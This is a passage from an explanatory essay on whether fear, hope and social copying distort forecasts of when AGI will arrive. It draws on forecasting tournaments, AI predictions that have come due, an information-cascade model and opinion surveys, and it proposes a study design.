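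Having time to prepare could push a forecast the other way. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, found that people judged a controllable event more likely when its outcome was extremely bad than when it was fairly neutral. They explain that underestimating a serious danger can do far more harm than overestimating it, so it makes sense to err on the high side. A person might say 30% for AGI by 2030 when the evidence suggests 20%, because being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. Saying 20% and preparing anyway would be clearer.

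De Molière and Harris (2016) couldn't replicate the results behind a third theory, and their combined analysis favoured no effect. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, had reported that having a stake in an event arouses people, and that they mistake this arousal for a sign that the event is likely, whether they want it or fear it. If that were true, both excitement and dread would lead people to expect AGI sooner.

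Hope and dread can therefore each move a forecast in either direction. The evidence that they affect forecasts is weaker for stated probabilities than for yes-or-no predictions.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence on what makes forecasters accurate comes from tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. One of them was the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe three methods that helped:

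- *Training* taught people about common biases and how to start from a reference class, meaning the record of similar past events. It also taught them to average several estimates when they had them.
- *Teaming* let forecasters share information and discuss the reasons for their beliefs.
- *Tracking* put the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams of "superforecasters".

The training took less than an hour, and over four years it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. Someone who would have scored 0.25 without training would score about 0.22 to 0.235 with it.

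Superforecasters had a larger advantage. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. If they had reached the top by luck, their scores should have fallen back toward the average the next year. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that their scores did not fall back in either of two consecutive years.

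*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examines who forecasts accurately, using more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events. Accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, and to be more open-minded. They also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often. Training and working in a team also improved accuracy.

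None of these predictors measures emotion. An open-minded forecaster who updates often could be calm or could be losing sleep over the news, and the project's results are consistent with both. The superforecasters' accuracy doesn't establish that they were detached. Few of the questions can have threatened their own jobs or families the way AGI might, so even a measure of their feelings would have left some doubt about how they would cope with AGI.

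The project does offer a list of habits that people with strong feelings can adopt. A frightened person can still look up a reference class or average two estimates.

### AI forecasts that have come due

Superforecasters have also made forecasts about AI, on a panel that has surveyed them alongside AI experts and the general public since June 2025. The experts took their time, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

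In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer and member of the panel, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
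|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

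Todd was more bullish than most of the panel about both tests, so the typical forecast was further off than his.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had given such an event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted rapid progress of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

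Todd attributes his errors to how he extended trends. He doesn't mention feelings, and a calm person could have made the same mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the curve he describes, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb quickly.

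Forecasters underestimated the speed of some changes, but most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, has published one quick check of the panel's forecasts. It uses a measure from the research group METR called the "time horizon", which is how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

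In the same survey, panellists gave timelines for AGI. AGI here meant a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

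The "2050" figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it puts the chance of AGI at roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), so the year with even odds falls between those dates.

Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier year than experts, 2047, with the same 80%. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their answers by 0.39 levels on average, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters have the best record in geopolitical forecasting and were among those most surprised by AI, but they also seem to have responded more than the others.

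### Predictions that came too early

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI might be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and "essentially all of the code" within twelve. When the six months ended in September 2025, people were still writing most of the world's software.

A year later the prediction had come true at Anthropic itself. The company stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. The filing doesn't cover other companies, and Amodei hadn't made clear whether "the code" meant all code or only Anthropic's. He was badly wrong if he meant all code, but at most a year late if he meant Anthropic's, since Claude may have passed 90% there before September.

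This fits a rule of thumb Todd suggests, that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it is likely to take six to 18 months.

Krizan and Windschitl count a wish as a source of bias only when the person can't affect the outcome, which makes it harder to blame Amodei's early date on hope. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so is more likely to win. Amodei could affect how much of Anthropic's code Claude wrote, and to that extent it was reasonable for his wishes to influence his forecast. He had much less control over what programmers did elsewhere.

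Critics also cite *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI that surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027 and soon takes over AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own dates later during 2025, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records. By November, Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In 2026 the two moved their dates earlier again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, describes their latest timelines as "slightly shorter".

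These revisions don't show that the scenario was wrong, since its main events aren't due until 2027. The authors had also presented 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, which can be much earlier than the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. A person might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030.

Todd quotes an estimate by the scenario authors' organisation that events have so far moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then.

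Other forecasters also changed their minds twice. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks several with good records. In 2025 only Todd moved his date earlier, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have been responding to the same new models, or partly to each other. The post's writer admits treating the other forecasters' changes as a reason to update too. That could be sensible, since these people know a lot, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

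### Why these results can't isolate emotion

Superforecasters' large misses show that careful, respected forecasters can be wrong about AI. Concluding that excited people forecast AI better would be a mistake, because nobody measured what the superforecasters, the experts or the company leaders were feeling, and the groups differ in other ways that matter.

Company leaders see models before the public does. They also have a financial motive to predict fast progress, and they choose what to predict and when, while panellists answer the questions they are given. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics, where predicting little change is often correct. Any of these differences could explain the results, even if emotion played no part.

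The direction of the surprise matters too. Excitement would have helped Ben if his forecasts had started too low, and a formula covers the general case. If a forecaster adds the same amount, d, to every one of their probabilities, their Brier score changes by

2d × (average forecast − share of events that happened) + d².

Suppose Jana gives AI milestones an average probability of 40%, and excitement then raises each forecast by 10 percentage points. If 60% of the milestones happen, her score changes by 2 × 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) + 0.01 = −0.03, which is an improvement. If only 30% happen, it changes by 2 × 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.3) + 0.01 = +0.03, so it worsens by the same amount.

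When most people underestimate how fast AI will progress, anything that pushes forecasts toward faster progress will tend to improve them, whether it is inside knowledge, hope, fear or a wish to impress investors. This happened with AI benchmarks over the past 18 months. The results from that period are also less informative than the number of questions suggests, because the same fast trend caused most of the misses. If AI progressed more slowly than expected for a few years, the same enthusiasts could score badly.

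A person who expected 32% on FrontierMath and saw 94% has good reason to wonder whether their AGI date is also too late. But these results don't settle anyone's AGI forecast, because a mathematics test has known answers and costs little to run, while the panel's definition of AGI requires good, affordable work in every office job. Forecasters could greatly underestimate progress on the test and still be roughly right about AGI, much as they were right to expect no large effect on employment.

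### A study that would isolate emotion

To find out whether emotion makes AI forecasts less accurate, researchers would have to change people's emotions while keeping everything else the same. The simple comparison between a film and a table of results would need several additions:

1. Recruit AI researchers, superforecasters and members of the public, and assign people within each group at random to a frightening, a hopeful or a neutral account of the same new AI system. Quiz everyone afterwards to check that they learned the same facts.
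2. Have someone outside the study write a large pool of questions that will resolve within a year, and draw from it at random. Word half of them so that "yes" means fast progress ("Will a model score above 80%?") and half so that it means slow progress ("Will the best score stay below 80%?"). Otherwise, a tendency to say yes when excited would look like a belief in fast progress.
3. Ask for probabilities before and after the account, since yes-or-no answers would mix beliefs with hopeful guesses. Pay people according to their Brier scores, so that they expect to earn most by stating what they believe.
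4. Have people rate their fear, hope and calm just before the second set of forecasts. If they did so after seeing the results, success or failure could colour the ratings.
5. Ask again a month later, to see whether any change lasts.

The researchers could then find out fairly quickly whether fear or hope shifts the probabilities, and in which direction, but it would take much longer to find out whether the shift makes the forecasts worse. Suppose excitement adds five percentage points to every forecast. By the formula above, this improves people's scores if their forecasts were more than 2.5 points too low on average, and worsens them otherwise. But with 100 independent questions that each have about even odds, luck alone typically moves the share of events that happen by about five points. A few chance results could therefore lead the researchers to conclude that excitement helps.

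Recruiting more forecasters wouldn't solve this, because they would all face the same outcomes. With 1,000 independent questions, the luck would shrink to about 1.6 points. But AI questions aren't independent, since one breakthrough can settle dozens of them. The study would therefore have to run for several years, ideally including some in which progress disappoints people.

The researchers could get an earlier, rougher answer by comparing people's probabilities with those of a strong forecaster that never saw the emotional accounts. That forecaster might be an AI system. The Hindustan Times reports that a July 2026 analysis found the best ones about as accurate as superforecasters on a changing set of questions. This comparison would remove much of the luck, but superforecasters underestimated AI, and an AI system might do the same. If it did, people whose excitement had moved them closer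 to the truth would seem to have been misled by it.

The study could also ask for the probability of AGI by 2035. The researchers couldn't score the answers for years, but they could check whether the frightening account changes this probability more than it changes the short-term ones. If it did, people's scores on benchmark questions would be a poor guide to how well they keep their feelings out of an AGI forecast.

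## Surveys and personal accounts of belief in short timelines

Nobody seems to have run such a study, so most of the evidence about feelings and AGI dates comes from opinion polls and from what people write about themselves and each other. Some of these writers, like the first LessWrong commenter, accuse people who expect AGI soon of following one another in an information cascade. Economists use that term in a fairly specific sense that requires neither emotion nor bad reasoning.

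### How a cascade works

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, define a cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice doesn't depend on their own private information. In their simplest example, people choose between two options in turn. The same example works for AGI:

- At the start, everyone thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2030.
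- Each person then privately receives one piece of evidence, which points to "early" or "late" and is right 70% of the time.
- One after another, they say yes or no to AGI by 2030. They give the answer they think more probable, and toss a coin if the odds are even. Everyone hears the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them.

Karim goes first. His evidence points to an early date, so he thinks AGI by 2030 is 70% likely and says yes. Lena can work out what Karim saw. If her own evidence also points to an early date, her probability is 84%. If it points to a late one, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and she tosses a coin. Suppose she says yes too.

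Milo can't tell whether Lena said yes because her evidence pointed to early AGI or because of a coin flip. If AGI is coming by 2030, the chance that she would say yes after Karim did is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If it isn't, the chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Her yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.65 = 1.31, while Karim's has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. Multiplying the two ratios gives Milo odds of 3.05 to 1, or about 75%, before he considers his own evidence.

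| | Probability if own evidence says "early" | Probability if own evidence says "late" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | 70% | 30% | Follows his evidence |
| Lena, after one yes | 84% | 50% | Yes, or a coin toss |
| Milo, after two yeses | 88% | 57% | Yes either way |

Milo says yes whatever his evidence is, so the next person learns nothing from his answer. She is in the same position he was in, and so is the hundredth person.

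A cascade starts as soon as one answer leads the other by two. If each piece of evidence is right with probability p, the chance that people end up in a correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)) = (0.7 × 1.7) / (2 × 0.79) ≈ 75%.

In the other 25% of cases, everyone after the first few people gives the wrong answer. If the first hundred people had shared their evidence instead of their answers, most of it would have supported the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

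Everyone in this example reasons correctly and nobody is excited or afraid, so copying can happen without the "vibes" in the first LessWrong commenter's definition. Copying isn't a mistake for Milo, since he is right 75% of the time when he copies and would be right only 70% of the time if he relied on his own evidence. But it harms the people after him, because they never learn what he saw.

Trusting yourself too much can help the group. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe research on overconfident people who rely on their own information when they should defer to others. If Lena always went with her own evidence, her answer would reveal it, and the chance of a correct cascade would rise to about 81%. A tester who is so impressed by a new model that they ignore everyone else's opinion may forecast poorly but still give other people useful information.

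An admired expert can have the opposite effect. If everyone knew that Karim's evidence was 71% reliable and everyone else's was 70%, Lena would copy him at once, and so would everyone after her. The group would then be right only 71% of the time. The ancient Hebrew high court avoided this problem by having its most junior judges vote first, and a forecasting team could do the same.

The example also shows that a rational cascade can't explain near-certainty. The hundredth person knows that most of the answers they have heard add no information, so they start from the same 75% as Milo. Someone who becomes 99% sure of AGI by 2030 after hearing a hundred friends say yes is counting the same evidence many times, as Dan did.

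Cascades are much less likely when people state probabilities. Lena would have said 84% or 50%, and Milo would have known what she had seen. But coarse answers bring the problem back. Suppose people could say only 0%, 50% or 100%, and received a penalty equal to the squared error. Karim's expected penalty would be 0.30 for saying 100% and 0.25 for saying 50%, so he would say 50% whatever his evidence, and nobody would learn anything from his answer.

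Cascades are also fragile. One piece of public evidence for a late date, no more reliable than anyone's private evidence, would lower the shared probability of an early date from 75% to 57%. The next person would then go by their own evidence again. If a community's predicted dates swing after minor news, the cause could be a cascade, but it could also be that each person is overreacting.

### The quarrel over Kevin Roose's essay

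In March 2025, Roose published an essay in the New York Times, *Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.*, and a public dispute over early dates for AGI followed. The essay, which the Oman Observer ran as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*, contains little about feelings despite its original title. Roose says he used to scoff at the idea of AGI and gives his reasons for changing his mind.

He was struck that the people building AI tended to be the most worried about how fast it was improving. Nobody at the social media companies he covered in 2010 had warned that their apps could cause chaos. He acknowledged that AI executives profit from hype, but pointed out that independent researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were saying similar things.

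He also cited results from a difficult mathematics competition, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 9% and its o1 model scored 74% several months later. A partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator said that a quarter of its current startups were using AI to write nearly all their code. Roose argued that people should prepare even if AGI took until 2036, because most of the recommended preparations, such as better cybersecurity, were sensible anyway.

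The agreement among insiders is harder to weigh than the test scores, which readers can check themselves. Roose quotes Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, as saying it had become a near-consensus that AGI would probably arrive this decade. People who work at the same few companies and go to the same parties may have far fewer independent opinions than that implies. But they see models before the public does, so some of them have evidence that outsiders lack.

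The technology critic Max Read objected to this kind of evidence in a newsletter shortly before the essay appeared. He was responding to earlier remarks by Roose, who had twice in a month been asked at a party whether he was feeling the AGI, and by the columnist Ezra Klein, who wrote that person after person had told him AGI was close. Read called this an appeal to vibes and rumours. He wrote that insiders had been whispering such things for years and had little credibility left on timelines.

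The latest AI tools could search the web and write long reports, and Klein thought one such report was at least as good as the median work his research teams could produce. Read, citing the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, thought these tools impressed people so much because people mistook an authoritative format for quality, much as early chatbot users had mistaken fluent conversation for understanding. Read conceded that AI had become much more reliable since 2022 and that he found it useful himself.

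After the essay came out, Read discussed it in CJR's *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025). He argued that "AGI" has no accepted, measurable definition, and that journalists who announce its arrival help AI companies raise money. He wanted journalists to avoid the term and describe what AI systems can do.

Gary Marcus criticized a different essay, in which Roose described using AI to build apps without knowing how to code, an experience that gave him "a feeling of A.I. vertigo". One of the apps suggested lunches from a photograph of a fridge. In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose*, Marcus pointed to a very similar program already online, which the AI system had probably seen in training. He added that the last 20% of a program is usually much harder to get right than the first 80%, and that someone who can't code can't fix the mistakes.

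This is a good objection to using the fridge app as evidence. An AI system that can copy a solution will succeed whether or not it could have built something new, so its success has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question. The objection doesn't affect the test scores or the preparation argument in the AGI essay.

Events have since settled several of the claims in this dispute:

- Roose predicted that an AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that people would argue about whether it counted. Both happened in September 2026, when OpenAI announced the AGI era and the makers of ARC-AGI-3 declined to call its new model AGI. Roose was predicting an announcement, though, which is easier to get right than the arrival of AGI.
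- Read wrote that evidence was gathering that progress was slowing. That was wrong, since AI went on to beat most forecasts on mathematics and programming tests. His advice to discount insiders also did badly, because company leaders turned out to be only slightly too optimistic by Todd's count. His complaint about the word "AGI" has held up better.
- Marcus doubted that AI could do more than reproduce familiar programs. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, which it can't have done by copying, and it writes most of Anthropic's code.

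Other predictions can't be tested yet. Marcus expected errors in AI-written code to persist for decades, and big projects to need skilled human architects for at least another decade or two. Amodei told Roose in February 2025 that a very large number of AI systems much smarter than humans at almost everything were a year or two away, meaning by February 2027 at the latest. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said AGI was three to five years away.

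The outcomes don't show whether Roose reasoned well or was swept along, since either can lead to a correct prediction. He has since left the Times and written a book about the race to build AGI. He now describes the essay in more measured terms, listing it on his website as his case for taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

### Fear among people who expect AGI

Some people in AI communities worry that fear is distorting their colleagues' judgement. In a 2022 essay on LessWrong, a writer called Valentine argued that some dread of AI comes from distress that people already had. Roughly, the argument is that a person in pain finds a frightening idea that seems to explain how they feel. The idea keeps their body in a state of emergency, which distracts them from the original pain. Valentine compared this to being drunk and urged readers who recognized themselves in the description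 to sober up.

If Valentine is right, this dread is an incidental emotion that looks like an integral one. It would probably push people's estimates towards early dates, because the prospect of AGI in 2080 wouldn't keep anyone in a state of emergency. People could look for signs of it in their own history. Someone who felt the same dread about nuclear war, and then about climate change, has more reason to suspect an older source than someone who first felt it after studying AI.

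Valentine's theory is also easy to misuse. An onlooker could use it to dismiss any frightened person without looking at their evidence, even though someone with a painful past can still be right about AI.

One commenter found it useful to pay attention to bodily reactions, and had used the technique on their own annoyance with the essay, but objected to the essay's choice between staying drunk and getting sober. They said people can do good work while they gradually come to terms with their emotions, and thought almost all important work in history had come from people partway through that process. Valentine later said he didn't think people had to deal with their traumas before starting work.

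A commenter in a discussion of METR's paper on task lengths was more concerned with groups, and described the AI safety community as a network of tightly connected clusters, divided partly by timelines. It is hard to stay calm if you believe that AGI may come in two years and will probably kill you. It is also hard to establish how benchmark scores relate to useful real-world work, so people rely on the mood around them, which is anxious. The commenter thought that fear in such a network amplifies itself.

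This differs from the cascade among Karim, Lena and Milo, because people who pass fear around can become steadily more certain. The commenter offered an unmeasured impression, admitted to not knowing which timelines were right, and called the tension justifiable. Like the frightened people, the writer of the post under discussion had been emotional, expressing frustration with the community's reasoning. The writer agreed with the commenter and regretted the combative tone.

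Enjoyment may also be involved, alongside fear and hope. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that people keep discussing dates because it feels like a game and they want to have the right answer. People who enjoy the game may follow the evidence more closely than others, but they may also find it harder to abandon a date they have defended in public.

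### Reasons to resist

Feelings can also keep people from taking AGI seriously. In the interview with Read, the journalist Camille Bromley wondered whether journalists tend to doubt that AI could replace them because they don't want it to. Read said he did see strong opposition among writers, artists and illustrators, and to some extent among programmers. He added that journalists had already watched software companies damage their business twice, and that many people in technology openly say they would be glad if it happened again.

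Bromley and Read described somewhat different reactions. A writer who can't bear the thought of being replaced may conclude that AI doesn't work, which would be the kind of wishful thinking Engelmann and colleagues found in people facing a shock. But Read compared the artists to the Luddites, who opposed machines because they threatened their living. An illustrator who opposes AI for that reason may well expect advanced AI soon. Someone who hears only the hostility can't tell whether the person thinks AI doesn't work or expects advanced AI soon.

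Social pressure also pushes people towards scepticism. Roose wrote that journalists who took AI progress seriously still risked being mocked as dupes or industry shills. A reporter could therefore adopt long timelines to avoid embarrassment, just as an engineer in San Francisco could adopt short ones.

Sun's account in *agi (disambiguation)* includes both kinds of pressure. For two years, Sun tried to shut out talk of AGI in San Francisco because the people who believed in it seemed immature and mystical. Then friends began to convert, one by one, which prompted Sun to investigate. Sun asked for introductions to the most "AGI-pilled" people they knew, put together a reading list and used AI models every day. Sun's eventual view rested partly on reading papers and testing models.

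Sun also thinks that the language, timelines and risk scenarios in policy debates all come from about 50 people in one small subculture. If so, a thousand people who cite an early date may represent only a few dozen independent judgements.

### What surveys of feelings and expectations measure

Personal accounts can't establish how common any of this is. Surveys reach far more people, but most measure either expectations or feelings, and they seldom examine how the two are related.

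In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In another survey the following month, 44% of the public expected this. The staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%.

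The two groups disagreed much less about what AI can already do than about how fast it will improve. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought an existing AI system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

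Excitement is one of many possible explanations. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that the staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models, while more of the public do manual or service work. The staff also have a financial interest in AI, and people who expected fast progress were presumably more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic.

The staff's other answers don't look much like the affect heuristic, because the staff expected more harm as well as more benefit. Most of them expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected 8% or less. Their answers also implied faster economic growth, at a median of 17.1% a year compared with the public's 5.4%. Carla would also expect more of both harm and benefit if she raised only her probability that AGI arrives soon.

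People can also think AI is moving quickly without expecting AGI soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. That answer compares the pace of AI with how ready people are for it, so someone who expects AGI in 2050 could give it as easily as someone who expects AGI in 2028. One truck driver told the reporters he could see a stream of self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Loewenstein and colleagues connect vivid images like this with strong feeling, but the driver's image doesn't include a date.

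Polls that do ask about feelings have found little recent change. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. A year earlier the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%. Between those two polls, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. The pace seems to have surprised many people without changing the balance of their feelings much.

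Many people also have mixed feelings about AI. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 61% said they felt anxious about the rise of AI and 48% said they felt excited about its possibilities. These add up to 109%, so at least 9% reported both feelings. A survey that makes people choose between the two would miss this overlap.

### Which way the influence runs

Surveys that compare people's expectations with their feelings have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the Claude users who delegated the most work to it expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year and were the most optimistic about what that would mean for their careers. But in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the users whose work AI had sped up the most were more worried about losing jobs to it.

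The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of* reports that people early in their careers thought AI could already do more of their work than experienced colleagues did, and were more concerned about job loss. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI experts expect much faster adoption than the public does, yet 73% of them are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. People who expect a lot from AI may therefore be either worried or hopeful.

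None of these comparisons uses a date for AGI, but a 2024 Swedish survey of 1,026 people did ask for one. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that only 28.4% thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, typically in more than 20 years. The researchers also grouped respondents by their other answers. In the "ambivalent" group, 65% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, compared with 11% of the "optimists". The survey can't show whether frightened respondents expect AGI sooner, because these labels describe predictions rather than feelings and the grouping left out the question about human-level AI.

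*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) comes closer, with surveys of US adults on both how threatening they found AI and when they expected AGI. Between 2021 and 2023, the perceived threat rose and people came to expect sentient AI sooner. ChatGPT's release during that period could have caused both changes, and the people who grew more worried may not be the same people who shortened their timelines.

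If a better survey found that worried people do expect AGI earlier, there would be at least three possible explanations. Expecting AGI soon might make people worry, worry might make them expect it sooner, or something else might cause both, such as their job, their friends or how often they use AI.

A shared cause can create a correlation even if worry and dates have no effect on each other. Imagine a survey of 100 programmers and 100 nurses:

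| | Expect AGI by 2030 | Don't expect it by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 60, of whom 36 worry | 40, of whom 24 worry |
| Nurses | 20, of whom 4 worry | 80, of whom 16 worry |
| Everyone | 80, of whom 40 worry (50%) | 120, of whom 40 worry (33%) |

Regardless of when they expect AGI, 60% of programmers and 20% of nurses worry. In the combined sample, people who expect AGI soon are considerably more likely to worry, because programmers are both more worried and more likely to expect it soon. A pollster who didn't ask about jobs might conclude that fear was distorting people's forecasts.

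In a March 2024 experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the timing of AI forecasts affects how much people worry. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that any forecast tended to increase concern about unemployment, but earlier dates generally didn't increase it more than later ones. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more credible.

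This is some evidence against the idea that early dates frighten people, but the test was weak because reading the forecasts barely changed people's own estimates of when jobs would disappear. Someone who reads "2026" and doesn't believe it has no new reason to worry. An engineer who comes to believe in a 2028 date after months of study might be affected quite differently.

The proposed study with frightening, hopeful and neutral accounts would test the other direction, whether feelings affect forecasts. It would be cheaper to start by adding questions about fear and hope to a panel that already surveys the same people repeatedly, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. If people's fear tended to rise in one survey and their dates to move earlier in the next, that would be a reason to suspect that fear was affecting the forecasts. But an event could produce the same pattern if it frightened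 people at once and changed their dates only after they had thought about it.
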